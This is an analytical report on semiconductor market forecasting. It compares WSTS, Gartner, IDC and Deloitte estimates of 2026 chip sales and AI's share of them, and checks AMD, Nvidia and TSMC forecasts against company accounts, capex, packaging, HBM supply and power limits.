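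TechInsights' *2023 Forecast, When Forecasting fails* says the market went from tight to saturated in June 2022 as inventories soared. Many people noticed, it says, but "few acted", and TechInsights includes itself among those slow to change their forecasts. Future Horizons had predicted in December 2021 that a downturn would start in the fourth quarter of 2022, and by August Penn was writing on SemiWiki that it had begun. Its 10% growth forecast for 2022 was still too high, because the downturn came earlier than it expected.

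A similar delay happened on the way up. Chip sales in the fourth quarter of 2025 were about $239 billion, going by the WSTS half-year totals and the quarterly growth rates in Manners. Four quarters at that level would total about $955 billion. Once those results were out in February 2026, a forecast of $975 billion for the year left almost no room for further growth, and the forecasts of 9.5% and 12% implied that sales would fall below the fourth-quarter level. Yet memory makers were telling investors to expect first-quarter revenue to rise from the previous quarter by 37% at Micron, 52% at Sandisk and 64% at Kioxia. Semiconductor Intelligence argued from the strong end of 2025 that growth above 20% was practically certain, and its own forecast of 30% was the highest in the group.

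Errors in forecasts for individual markets can also partly offset each other in the total. Hutcheson (2025) notes in *The Chip Insider's Strategic Forecast for 2025* that phones, cars and PCs with AI features all disappointed in 2024, but total chip sales still beat most forecasts because of AI in data centers. A forecaster who had predicted those weak markets correctly but still underestimated AI would have been further off on the total.

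Forecasters perhaps deserve some sympathy for 2026, because no method based on past growth rates would have predicted growth of 127%. Since 2014, yearly growth has had a standard deviation of slightly more than 10 points, according to TechInsights, so 127% is almost 12 standard deviations above average. TechInsights' *Can’t forecast?* advises colleagues to react quickly and to take comfort in getting the direction right. That is sensible advice for a company that can change its orders every month, but less useful to a government or a memory maker deciding on a factory that will take years to build.

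### How far to trust the forecast for 2027

The table shows the errors in WSTS forecasts at different horizons, including the forecast in WSTS (2024). The horizon is the time from publication to the end of the year being forecast.

| Published | Year forecast | Horizon | Forecast ($ billion) | Outcome ($ billion) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2025 | 1 month | 772 | 796 | −3% |
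| Mid-2022 | 2022 | about 7 months | 647 | 574 | +13% |
| June 2024 | 2024 | about 7 months | 611 | 631 | −3% |
| June 2026 | 2026 | 7 months | 1,511 | 1,803 (estimate) | −16% |
| December 2025 | 2026 | 13 months | 975 | 1,803 (estimate) | −46% |
| Mid-2022 | 2023 | about 19 months | 680 | 527 | +29% |
| June 2024 | 2025 | about 19 months | 687 | 796 | −14% |

WSTS now expects sales of $2,599 billion in 2027, an increase of 44%. The December estimate implies sales of about $1,100 billion in the second half of 2026, or $2,200 billion a year, and the 2027 forecast is only 18% above that rate. Like the 2026 forecast, it is therefore more cautious than it looks.

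If WSTS overestimated 2027 by as much as it overestimated 2023, sales would be about $2,010 billion, still more than in 2026. But the forecast depends heavily on memory, which WSTS expects to bring in more than $1,500 billion. If memory makers sold the quantity WSTS expects at half the price it expects, total chip sales would be about $1,850 billion, hardly more than in 2026. Memory prices have fallen that far before, and the factories now under construction make another such fall more likely, though Gartner expects tight supply, which suggests the fall would come in 2028 rather than 2027.

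## AI's share of 2026 chip sales: Gartner, IDC and Deloitte

WSTS divides the market by type of chip, not by what buyers do with the chips, so its forecasts don't say how much of the $1.8 trillion comes from AI. Other firms have tried to estimate this, and their answers for 2026 range from about 30% to about half. They all make the same division:

AI share = chip revenue attributed to AI ÷ total chip revenue

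The sources disagree about both numbers.

| Source | AI revenue ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | AI share | Chips counted as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, early 2026 | about 500 | 975 | roughly half | Accelerators, other processors, networking, memory and power chips for AI |
| Gartner, April | about 396 | 1,320 | about 30% | AI processors, HBM and networking |
| IDC, April | 477 | 1,288 | 37% | All chips in data centers, whether or not they run AI |
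| Gartner, August | about 568 | 1,555 | 36.5% | An "AI data center ecosystem", with no exact list |

### What each source counts

The narrowest counts cover little more than accelerators. For 2025, the research firm Omdia (2025) expected $207 billion in sales of GPUs and other AI accelerators in data centers, and TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) put AI processors and accelerator cards at $220 billion. These figures are 26% to 28% of WSTS's total for the year.

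An accelerator needs many other chips around it. EMSNow's *Powering AI*, a summary of a study by SIA and Deloitte, reports that one AI server rack contains more than 4,500 packaged chips. In a rack with 72 GPUs, that would be over 60 chips per GPU. They include the processors that coordinate the GPUs, networking chips, ordinary DRAM, flash memory, and many power chips and controllers. The cheap supporting chips account for most of the chips but only about 10% of the value. Memory makes up about a quarter of the cost of parts in a high-end rack, according to Deloitte, so including or excluding it changes AI's share of chip sales much more than including or excluding power chips.

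Gartner seems to have changed its definition during 2026. In January, it counted processors, HBM and networking, and attributed nearly a third of 2025 sales, about $260 billion, to AI. In April, it expected AI's share to be about 30% in 2026. AI revenue would grow by half, but the rest of the market would grow faster because of memory prices.

In August, Gartner instead used the term "AI data center ecosystem", which is probably broader. It said AI data centers need ordinary processors, power management, analog chips and optical links, among other things. Its forecast of AI chip revenue for 2026 was about $172 billion higher than in April, but its forecast for all chips other than memory had risen by only $31 billion. At least $141 billion of the increase must therefore come from memory or from chips that Gartner had not previously counted as AI.

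IDC's *Semiconductor Market to Surge Past the Trillion-Dollar Threshold* (2026) counts chips by where they are used. Its $477 billion for data centers includes chips in servers that handle email or bank payments, so it is too high as a measure of AI. IDC doesn't state how much of the $477 billion is memory, but the amount follows from its other figures. It expects $693.5 billion of non-memory sales, including $406.3 billion outside data centers and therefore $287 billion inside them. Subtracting that $287 billion from the $477 billion leaves about $190 billion of data center memory, which is 32% of all memory revenue. After processors, accelerators and networking, only about $6 billion of the $287 billion is left for power chips and similar parts, so IDC probably records most of those under other markets.

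Deloitte also defines generative AI chips broadly, describing them in its outlook for 2025 as a mix of CPUs, GPUs, data center communications chips, memory, power chips "and more".

The data center figures leave out AI in phones and PCs. Revenue from these devices depends on whether a forecaster counts only the AI circuits or the whole processor around them. Deloitte suggested prices of about $30 for the circuits in a PC and $3 at most for those in a phone. It expected half of 273 million PCs and 30% of 1.24 billion phones to have them in 2025, which comes to about $5 billion, less than 1% of the chip market. The circuits usually take up a few square millimeters of a much larger chip, and counting the whole chip could add tens of billions of dollars, since IDC expects phone chips to bring in $90 billion in 2026.

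Gartner's January figure may include some of these. Gartner reported more than $200 billion of AI processor sales in 2025, but its vendor table gives Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD a combined $192.5 billion for all their chips. Those three companies would fall short of the AI total even if they sold only AI processors. The rest could be processors for AI phones and PCs, or chips cloud companies design for themselves. Gartner may also have valued Nvidia's products differently in the two counts.

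### Deloitte's step from $300 billion to $500 billion

Deloitte's share is the highest because of an adjustment it explains in a footnote. It first estimated 2026 AI chip sales at about $300 billion. In December 2025, WSTS raised its forecast for the whole chip market by $175 billion, and Deloitte attributed the entire increase to AI. This brought its estimate to $475 billion, which it rounded up to about $500 billion.

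| Step | AI revenue ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 300 | 800 | 37.5% |
| Add the whole WSTS revision | 475 | 975 | 48.7% |
| Round up | 500 | 975 | 51.3% |

Without the adjustment, Deloitte would have published nearly the same share as IDC and Gartner did later. It had some reason to favor a high estimate because it had underestimated generative AI chip sales for 2024, forecasting just over $50 billion and later putting the actual figure at over $125 billion.

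Memory accounts for roughly $95 billion of the $175 billion revision, which Deloitte attributed entirely to AI demand because other markets were weak. Deloitte's outlook gives about $200 billion for memory in 2026, citing a WSTS release from August 2025, while WSTS forecast $295 billion in December. Some of the increase is HBM and other memory for AI servers, but Deloitte also reports that consumer memory prices rose about fourfold between September and November 2025. The revenue from those higher prices could belong in an estimate of AI's indirect effect on chip sales, but Deloitte describes the $500 billion as sales of AI chips.

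The adjustment also leaves too little revenue for other chips. If AI chips bring in $500 billion of $975 billion, all others bring in $475 billion. Gartner's January count for 2025 was about $530 billion, so Deloitte's figures imply a fall of about 10%. In August, Gartner forecast that sales of these other chips would rise to about $990 billion, mostly because memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers became so expensive. Later estimates are fairly close to Deloitte's $500 billion for AI chips, but not to its estimate of AI's share of sales.

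The SIA and Deloitte study implies a similar amount. It projects $1.2 trillion of chip sales for AI data centers in 2028, after growth of 56.3% a year from 2025. Working backward at that rate gives $314 billion for 2025 and $491 billion for 2026. Sales for 2025 through 2028 then add up to $2.8 trillion, which matches the study's own total, so these are probably close to the study's yearly figures. Deloitte took part in both estimates, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

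Another footnote explains Deloitte's count of 20 million AI chips. An unnamed leading manufacturer has secured 800,000 wafers for its main chip and gets about 20 chips from each, or 16 million. Deloitte assumes this company has 80% of the market, which brings the total to 20 million. Deloitte's error in printing 0.2% of all chips instead of 0.002% may have come from the previous year's outlook, in which "less than 0.2%" referred to wafers.

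The comparison is also flawed because the 20 million includes only accelerators, while the $500 billion also covers memory, processors and power chips. If every accelerator came with as many other chips as in the SIA and Deloitte rack, the total would be about 1.25 billion chips, or 0.12% of units. So 0.2% is roughly right for all the chips in AI servers, though Deloitte didn't calculate it that way.

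### Dividing each figure by each total

Sources differ on total chip sales even for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry on track to hit $1 trillion in sales in 2026* reports SIA's figure of $791.7 billion, which is based on WSTS data that WSTS later revised to $795.6 billion. Gartner raised its total from $793 billion in January to $805 billion in April and $809 billion in August. IDC puts the total at $843 billion. AI revenue of $260 billion would be 33% of the lowest total and 31% of the highest.

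The 2026 totals differ much more, mainly because forecasters published them at different points in the memory price rise. TechInsights also forecast $1.42 trillion in May. The next table shows each AI figure as a share of four of these totals, the last being the December estimate of $1,803 billion that EconoTimes reported. Shares calculated from a source's own total are in bold.

| AI revenue | ÷ $975 billion (WSTS, December 2025) | ÷ $1,288 billion (IDC, April) | ÷ $1,555 billion (Gartner, August) | ÷ $1,803 billion (WSTS, December 2026) |
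|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, $477 billion | 48.9% | **37.0%** | 30.7% | 26.5% |
| Deloitte, $500 billion | **51.3%** | 38.8% | 32.2% | 27.7% |
| Gartner, $568 billion | 58.2% | 44.1% | **36.5%** | 31.5% |

Switching between the firms' forecasts of AI chip revenue changes AI's share of 2026 sales by 5 to 9 percentage points, while switching between their forecasts of total chip sales changes it by 22 to 27. Deloitte's estimate of "half" and IDC's 37% are based on almost the same AI revenue. IDC would have reported 49% if it had used Deloitte's total.

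The close match between IDC and Gartner is partly luck. IDC counted all data centers at the memory prices it expected in April, while Gartner counted only AI data centers at the much higher prices it expected in August. IDC's broader definition and Gartner's higher prices have about the same effect on the share.

The last column doesn't give current estimates, because memory is in both the AI figure and the total, and a forecaster who raises one for higher memory prices has to raise the other too. Gartner's August figure can be roughly updated using WSTS's December estimate, which is $186 billion higher for memory and $62 billion higher for everything else. If a third of the extra memory revenue comes from AI data centers, similar to IDC's split, AI revenue rises to about $630 billion, or 35% of the new total. If all the extra non-memory revenue also comes from AI, AI revenue rises to $692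 billion, or 38%. AI's direct share of 2026 chip sales is therefore probably a little over a third.

### A 2025 share from company accounts

Company accounts allow a check on these estimates, but adding up the companies' revenues can count the same memory twice. SK Hynix sells HBM to Nvidia, which mounts it beside a GPU and sells the two together. The price of the HBM is then included in both companies' revenue.

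Nvidia's data center revenue was $193.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to *AI Compute Infrastructure*. Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI chip sales in its 2025 fiscal year. AMD reported about $17 billion of data center sales, which include ordinary server processors. Gartner put HBM sales at just over $30 billion. The fiscal years don't match the calendar exactly, and these figures leave out smaller suppliers.

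| Running total | AI revenue ($ billion) | Share of WSTS's $796 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data center revenue | 194 | 24% |
| Plus Broadcom and AMD | 231 | 29% |
| Plus HBM | 261 | 33% |

Including the last row counts HBM twice, since nearly all of it is already inside the accelerators in the rows above. Without that row, AI's share is 29%. If WSTS's total also includes the HBM twice, the total should be $30 billion smaller, which raises the share to 30%.

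It is uncertain whether WSTS's total counts HBM twice. Claus Aasholm, an independent analyst, adds up the sales of close to 100 chip companies. In *The deconstruction of a Semiconductor Cycle*, Aasholm (2025) explains that his total closely matches WSTS's only if he treats all of Nvidia's revenue as chip sales and counts HBM both times it is sold. In *The Semiconductor Industry Overview, Q4-25*, Aasholm (2026) writes that none of the AI computing companies is a member of WSTS. If so, the industry's standard statistics rely on an estimate of sales by Nvidia, the world's largest chip vendor.

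This is indirect evidence, because other combinations could produce the same total. It also fits poorly with WSTS's figures for logic chips, which came to about $300 billion in 2025. If those included all $194 billion of Nvidia's data center revenue, only about $106 billion would remain for all other logic chips. Gartner estimates that Qualcomm, Broadcom and MediaTek alone sold $90 billion of chips, most of them logic. WSTS therefore probably counts less than all of Nvidia's revenue, or puts some of it in other categories.

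Many analysts avoid the overlap by dividing an accelerator's value among its suppliers. McKinsey's *Hiding in plain sight* describes the usual method, which credits the processor and packaging to a company such as Nvidia and the HBM to the memory maker. Analysts also subtract an amount for the software that comes with a GPU. They leave out chips that cloud companies make for their own use, because those chips have no sale price.

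Nvidia's apparent share of the chip market depends heavily on the method used. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor market tops $200 billion in Q3 2025* (2025) cites Semiconductor Intelligence figures of $57.0 billion for Nvidia's full quarterly revenue and $208 billion for the world market, which would give Nvidia 27%. Gartner gives Nvidia 15.8% for the whole year, with revenue of $125.7 billion. That is $68 billion less than Nvidia's data center revenue alone, presumably because Gartner excludes memory, circuit boards, cables and other parts of complete systems.

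Gartner's treatment of Nvidia has also changed. In February 2025, Gartner (2025) put Nvidia's 2024 chip revenue at $46.0 billion and the world market at $626.0 billion. Its final results two months later (Gartner, 2025) gave Nvidia 11.7% of $655.9 billion, or $76.7 billion. Nvidia's figure rose by $30.7 billion and the world total by $29.9 billion, so Nvidia accounted for essentially all of the revision. Gartner probably began counting more of Nvidia's systems as chips, which would also help explain the high 2024 baseline behind its lower growth rate for 2025.

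Using Gartner's figure for Nvidia instead of Nvidia's own gives AI a lower share of 2025 chip sales. Nvidia's $126 billion, the $37 billion from Broadcom and AMD, and $30 billion of HBM add up to $193 billion, or about 24% of Gartner's 2025 total. This assumes Gartner has already taken the HBM out of Nvidia's revenue, so that adding it doesn't count it twice. Counting the systems Nvidia sells, not just the chips, raises the share to 29% to 30%. The 33% in the table is too high for this set of companies. Gartner's "nearly one-third" could be right if it includes chips that are missing here, such as ordinary memory in AI servers, in-house designs and Huawei's Ascends.

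### How memory prices change the share

Changes in memory prices can alter AI's share of chip sales on their own. IDC's April forecast is useful for showing this because it can be split into memory and other chips, both inside and outside data centers. Suppose quantities stay the same but all memory becomes 72% more expensive, enough to raise IDC's $595 billion of memory revenue to WSTS's December estimate of $1,023 billion.

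| | Data centers ($ billion) | Everything else ($ billion) | Data center share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC's April forecast | 477 | 811 | 37.0% |
| All memory costs 72% more | 614 | 1,103 | 35.8% |
| The same, with the whole increase attributed to data centers | 906 | 811 | 52.8% |

In the second row, data centers spend $137 billion more on the same chips, yet their share falls slightly because memory makes up 40% of the value of their chips and 50% elsewhere. A uniform rise in memory prices lowers AI's share whenever memory is a smaller part of AI's purchases than of everyone else's.

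The third row applies Deloitte's treatment of the WSTS revision to the price rise, which raises AI's share to over half. Sales are the same in the second and third rows, so the 17-percentage-point gap comes entirely from whether a forecaster classifies memory sales by who paid for the memory or by why its price rose.

Actual memory prices didn't all rise together. Buyers agree on HBM prices well in advance, as Aasholm notes, so a shortage raises the price of ordinary memory first. AI's share then falls under a definition that includes HBM but no other memory, which probably explains why Gartner's figure fell from nearly a third in 2025 to about 30% in its April forecast for 2026. But Deloitte expected prices for the DRAM in AI servers to rise about fourfold in 2026, more than the 125% that Gartner forecast for DRAM in general. If AI buyers face larger increases than others, AI's share will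 rise under a broad definition that includes all their memory.

High margins on accelerators also raise AI's share of revenue. By Aasholm's count, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Marvell had 34% of chip revenue in the third quarter of 2025 but 19% of the industry's inventory, which companies value at production cost. Inventory also depends on how fast products sell, so the inventory figure is only a rough guide to AI's share of production. But the gap suggests that a price war among accelerator makers could cut AI's share of revenue considerably, even if AI used more chips.

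### The shares forecast for 2030

IDC expects data center chips to bring in $843 billion of a $1.75 trillion market in 2030, or 48%. Gartner expects the category it calls the AI data center ecosystem to exceed 53%. IDC's category includes data centers that don't run AI, so the gap between the two forecasts for AI alone is wider than these percentages imply.

For AI's share of chip revenue to rise from 36.5% to 53% in four years, AI chip revenue has to grow about 18% a year faster than revenue from all other chips. This could happen whether AI chip revenue grows quickly or slowly. If revenue from other chips stays at about $990 billion, AI chip revenue has to nearly double, from $568 billion to about $1,110 billion. If cheaper memory reduces revenue from other chips to $600 billion, AI chip revenue has to reach only about $680 billion, a rise of 19% over the four years. A government that used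 the 53% share to estimate future demand for AI chips could badly overestimate or underestimate it.

IDC gives dollar amounts, which are easier to test. They imply growth of about 15% a year for data center chips and 3% for everything else. IDC also expected memory prices to normalize by 2030 but stay above their level before the AI boom. Its forecast of $1.75 trillion in total sales for 2030 already looks too low, since WSTS's December estimate for 2026 is higher. The 48% could still be right, but only if AI and the rest of the market have both outgrown IDC's forecast by about the same proportion, or if a fall in memory prices brings the total back down.

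## Forecasts by AMD, Nvidia and TSMC

AMD, Nvidia and TSMC publish their own forecasts of AI chip demand, and they see customers' orders months before outside forecasters such as Gartner and IDC do. Nearly all their forecasts so far have been too low, even though the companies benefit when investors expect high demand and so have a reason to exaggerate.

AMD publishes an addressable market, its estimate of all the sales open to it and its rivals in a given year. It applies a yearly growth rate to a starting figure, and bases that rate largely on what customers say they plan to build. Nvidia reports "visibility", the revenue it expects by a certain date from orders and customers' plans. TSMC gives a growth rate for its own AI revenue. Readers can check Nvidia's and TSMC's numbers against each company's accounts, but checking AMD's means adding up the sales of the whole industry.

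### AMD's addressable market

| Date | What AMD counted | Starting figure ($ billion) | Forecast ($ billion) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Data center accelerators | 30 (2023) | 150 (2027) | 50% |
| December 2023 | Data center accelerators | 45 (2023) | 400 (2027) | over 70% |
| October 2024 | Data center accelerators | 45 (2023) | 500 (2028) | over 60% |
| November 2025 | Accelerators, CPUs and networking | about 200 (2025) | over 1,000 (2030) | over 40% |
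| July 2026 | Accelerators, possibly with whole systems | about 200 (2025) | about 1,400 (2030) | over 45% |

The largest proportional increase came in December 2023, when AMD nearly tripled its estimate of the 2027 AI chip market to $400 billion. Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate As CEO Continues To Urge* (2023) gives the old and new figures, and The Star's *AMD forecasts $45 billion AI chip market this year* (2023) dates the old ones to June. AMD raised its estimate of the 2023 market by half, and a higher growth rate accounted for the rest of the increase. The Next Platform wrote at the time that $400 billion seemed "impossibly large" next to a recent IDC forecast for servers.

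AMD's *Advancing AI 2024* (2024) forecast in October 2024 that the market would grow from $45 billion in 2023 to $500 billion in 2028. This may have been a cut from AMD's earlier forecast of $400 billion in 2027, even though the total is higher. Growing at a constant rate to $500 billion would take 62% a year, and the market would reach only $309 billion in 2027. If AMD still expected $400 billion that year, it was expecting growth to slow to 25% in 2028. AMD repeated the $500 billion forecast in June 2025, according to Forrester's *AMD Advancing AI 2025* (2025).

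AMD's November 2025 forecast of a $1 trillion market in 2030 was hardly more optimistic than its earlier forecast of $500 billion in 2028. The earlier figure covered only accelerators, while the new one added CPUs and networking, according to CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share* (2025). If the accelerator market reached $500 billion in 2028 and then grew 40% a year, roughly the rate Wallstreetcn's *Dr. Lisa Su* (2025) reports from the same event, it would reach $980 billion in 2030 without any CPUs.

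The July 2026 revision was a real increase. AMD (2026) forecast a market of about $1.4 trillion in 2030 for accelerators alone, though S&P Global (2026) describes this as the market for accelerators "and system", so it may include more of the server than the 2024 figure did. CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings* (2026) gives the growth rate as more than 55% a year, but that would make the market almost $1.8 trillion, so the "over 45%" on AMD's slides is probably right.

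AMD's forecast for server CPUs rose even faster. In May, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The $120 Billion Growth Driver Sitting Inside AMD's AI Juggernaut* (2026), AMD raised its expected growth rate from about 18% a year to over 35% and forecast a market of at least $120 billion in 2030. Two months later it raised that forecast to $220 billion. At the old growth rate, the market would have grown from $26 billion in 2025 to about $60 billion in 2030.

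AMD now forecasts a total market of about $2 trillion in 2030. SentiSense's *AMD lifts its 2030 AI market estimate to $2 trillion* (2026) treats this figure as the AI chip market, but the figure also includes processors for PCs and embedded devices.

### Nvidia's visibility

In November 2025 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company expected half a trillion dollars of revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin chips between the start of 2025 and the end of 2026 (Rev, *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call*). Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) instead reported this as spending over the next 14 months. Nvidia had already delivered $150 billion of the total, according to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*, which left $350 billion to come.

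In February, NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2026. Revenue in the two quarters to late October was $96.2 billion and then $115.8 billion, and the company expects $130 billion in the current quarter. If revenue in the quarter that ended in April was about $82 billion, halfway between the quarters before and after it, the five quarters total $492 billion. About 93% of that is data center revenue. Adding the first $150 billion to the data center portion gives roughly $600 billion, a fifth more than Kress had forecast. This total includes a few billion dollars of older chips.

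In March 2026 Huang extended the estimate to at least $1 trillion through the end of 2027. In August Nvidia gave its first growth forecast for a full year ahead. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company expected revenue to grow 70% in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028). Analysts had expected 44%. Nvidia has since raised its forecast to 75%, which Kress repeated on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). That growth would bring revenue from about $424 billion in the current fiscal year to roughly $740 billion, including about $690 billion from data centers. Nvidia's guidance for the current quarter excludes sales of AI chips to China.

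These numbers are hard to reconcile with AMD's growth rate. A market that grows at a constant annual rate from $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030 would be worth about $435 billion in 2027, far less than Nvidia alone expects to sell. Either AMD's forecast includes much less of each system than Nvidia's revenue does, or the market AMD describes would have to grow very fast until 2027 and much more slowly afterward.

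Nvidia also estimates what the whole industry will spend on AI infrastructure, including buildings, power and cooling. In March 2025 Huang expected annual spending on data centers to reach $1 trillion by 2028. In August Nvidia estimated $3 trillion to $4 trillion "by the end of the decade", which could have meant annual or cumulative spending. By November it had specified that the figure was annual.

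### TSMC's growth guidance

TSMC first disclosed the size of its AI business in July 2023, when it said processors for AI servers made up about 6% of its revenue. It expected revenue from these processors to grow nearly 50% a year for five years and reach a low-teens percentage of the total. They passed that share in 2024.

In January 2025 TSMC changed what it counted as AI revenue, leaving out CPUs and adding the controller chips at the bottom of HBM stacks. It expected AI revenue to double in 2025 and to grow at a mid-40s percentage rate each year from 2024 to 2029. A year later it raised that rate to the mid-to-high 50s. Starting from about $12.6 billion in 2024, revenue would reach $81 billion in 2029 at 45% annual growth and $120 billion at 57%.

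TSMC's AI revenue is much smaller than Nvidia's because Nvidia's price includes its own margin, the memory and the rest of the system. TSMC's forecast is therefore closer to a measure of how much silicon AI will need.

### The record so far

The table calculates percentage error the same way as for the WSTS forecasts. For AMD's market estimates and TSMC's first forecast, the 2025 figure assumes steady growth from the starting year.

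| Forecast | What it was for | Forecast ($ billion) | Outcome ($ billion) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, June 2023 | Accelerator market in 2025 | 68 | about 200 | −66% |
| AMD, December 2023 | Accelerator market in 2025 | 134 | about 200 | −33% |
| AMD, October 2024 | Accelerator market in 2025 | 118 | about 200 | −41% |
| AMD, October 2023 | Its own AI chip sales in 2024 | over 2 | over 5 | about −60% |
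| TSMC, July 2023 | Its AI revenue in 2025 | 9.4 | about 22 | −57% |
| Nvidia, November 2025 | Blackwell and Rubin, 2025 and 2026 | 500 | about 600 | −17% |
| Nvidia, August 2026 | Revenue in the next quarter | 108 | 115.8 | −7% |

AMD itself estimated the outcome for the accelerator market, but Omdia and TechInsights arrived at similar figures. Only TSMC's forecast that its AI revenue would double in 2025 may have been too high. That revenue rose from just under a mid-teens percentage of $90 billion in total revenue to a high-teens percentage of $122.5 billion, which is probably a little less than double, though TSMC's percentages are too vague to be sure.

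### Checking against the buyers' budgets

Outsiders can estimate AI chip purchases from the capital expenditure (capex) that the largest cloud companies report every quarter. They multiply capex by the share spent on servers, then by the share of server spending that goes to AI chips.

IDC expected Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta to spend about $600 billion on capex in 2026. Google's parent, Alphabet, has said that about 60% of its capex goes to servers, and Microsoft has said that about two-thirds of its capex goes to short-lived assets, mainly processors. If the four companies spend 62% of their combined capex on servers, that comes to $372 billion. Some of that goes to ordinary servers, storage, casings and assembly, but none of the four publishes the split. If 70% goes to accelerators and their memory and networking, the total for those is about $260 billion.

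According to Gerut, Huang told investors in August that customers other than the largest cloud companies made up about half of Nvidia's business. The largest cloud companies would then account for about $195 billion of Nvidia's data center revenue this year. That leaves $65 billion of their chip spending for AMD's chips and the ones Google and Amazon design themselves, which seems reasonable. Adding the $195 billion that Nvidia's other customers spend brings the whole market to about $455 billion.

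The capex figure is probably the weakest input, because memory became much more expensive during the year and the companies may have spent more than IDC expected. If capex were $700 billion, the market estimate would be about $500 billion. Adding rental payments to capex can also count the same chips twice. When Microsoft rents GPUs from a smaller cloud company, that company's capex already includes them.

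If AI hardware takes 43% of capex everywhere, as it does in this calculation, the world spent about $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is two years earlier than Huang predicted in March 2025, and his $1 trillion covered data centers of all kinds. At the same ratio, AMD's forecast of $1.4 trillion of accelerators in 2030 implies $3.2 trillion of infrastructure, within Nvidia's range of $3 trillion to $4 trillion. The two long-range forecasts are consistent, but the companies share many customers, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that either forecast is right.

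By the same method, Nvidia's guidance for next year requires the four companies to increase their capex from $600 billion to about $1.06 trillion, assuming Nvidia's data center revenue rises to $690 billion and nothing else in the calculation changes. Signed contracts give some support for that increase. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Kress's figure of $2.5 trillion for the cloud industry's backlog of services ordered but not yet delivered, up from about $2 trillion three months earlier.

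How much of that backlog turns into revenue will depend heavily on a few AI developers. Kress estimated that the leading AI labs would provide about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2026 and about a quarter of its business in 2027. On those figures, the labs would account for about two-fifths of Nvidia's expected growth. They still need outside investors to pay for much of their computing.

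### Checking against packaging and memory

A second estimate, based on supply, is the smaller of the number of chips that packaging would allow and the number that HBM would allow, as with the estimate for Huawei's chips.

| Step | Packaging (TSMC) | HBM (all three makers) |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 90,000 | 350,000 |
| Good units from each wafer | 14 packages | 23 stacks |
| Needed for each accelerator | 1 package | 8 stacks |
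| Accelerators a year | about 15 million | about 12 million |

TSMC's packaging target is 125,000 wafers a month, but the table assumes an average of 90,000 because TSMC started the year far below the target and a finished package takes a few months to become a sale. About 16 packages the size of Blackwell's fit on a wafer, and the table assumes that 14 work. For HBM, 350,000 wafers a month is a rough assumption, since the makers don't publish the number. A wafer holds about 530 HBM dies. If 65% of them work, each stack uses 12, and 80% of stacks survive assembly, a wafer yields 23 stacks.

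HBM is the tighter limit, at 12 million accelerators. If Nvidia gets 60% of them, or 7.2 million, and earns $50,000 on each, including its share of the server, its revenue would be $360 billion. The other 4.8 million are mostly chips that cloud companies design for themselves, which cost far less. At $15,000 each they add $72 billion, for a total of about $430 billion.

The supply-side estimate is $430 billion and the buyer-side estimate is $455 billion. The estimate for Nvidia alone is 8% below the roughly $390 billion that its results and guidance imply. The inputs are too uncertain to expect agreement this close. If only 55% of HBM dies worked, the supply estimate would fall to $365 billion, and if packaging were the limit, it would rise to about $540 billion. Epoch AI's count of 5.9 million Nvidia chips in 2026 is also lower than 7.2 million, and would require revenue of about $66,000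 per chip to reach $390 billion. The two methods can rule out a large error, such as Nvidia selling twice as many chips as its customers can pay for or its suppliers can make, but they can't establish whether the market was worth $400 billion or $500 billion.

### Electric power as a limit

A third limit is the power available to run the chips. The calculation is simple:

Most that buyers can install = new power for AI data centers × chip revenue per gigawatt

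At 1.8 kilowatts each, 7.2 million Nvidia chips need 13 gigawatts, excluding cooling, which is roughly the output of 13 large nuclear reactors. In November 2025 Huang said Nvidia earned about $30 billion for each gigawatt of Blackwell systems and would earn more with Rubin. At $30 billion per gigawatt, $390 billion also corresponds to 13 gigawatts.

At $35 billion per gigawatt, installing $690 billion worth of hardware in fiscal 2028 would require about 20 gigawatts of power. If buyers could find only 15 gigawatts, they could install $525 billion worth. Nvidia's total revenue would then be around $575 billion, almost exactly what analysts had forecast before the company gave its guidance.

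AMD's customers plan to deploy about 3 gigawatts of its systems in 2027. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that when an analyst asked whether those customers would have the financing and land, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, replied that AMD had good visibility into land and power and knew which data centers its GPUs were going to. According to SentiSense, AMD expects AI GPU sales in the low $40 billions in 2027, or about $14 billion per gigawatt.

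Power limits the use of chips more strictly than their sale. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in, though Nvidia had already booked the revenue from them. A power shortage could therefore take a few quarters to reduce chip sales, until buyers with full warehouses stopped ordering. When Huang was asked that month whether power, financing, memory or foundry capacity was the biggest bottleneck, he said that all of them were constraints but that planning could solve them, according to VectorShift (2025).

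### What sellers know and what they want

The sellers' main advantage in forecasting is early information. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI300 Ramp, GPT-4 Performance, ASP & Volumes* estimated in 2023 that AMD needed about seven months to go from starting a wafer to finishing a board of eight GPUs. Customers have to order at least that far ahead, so AMD already knows most of its sales for the next two quarters.

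TSMC is arguably in the best position of the three, because it makes chips for nearly all the rival designers and doesn't need to guess which will win. But it has to spend billions on factories before the orders arrive. Wei said in January 2026 that the size of the investment made him nervous and that he had asked cloud companies for evidence that AI was helping their businesses.

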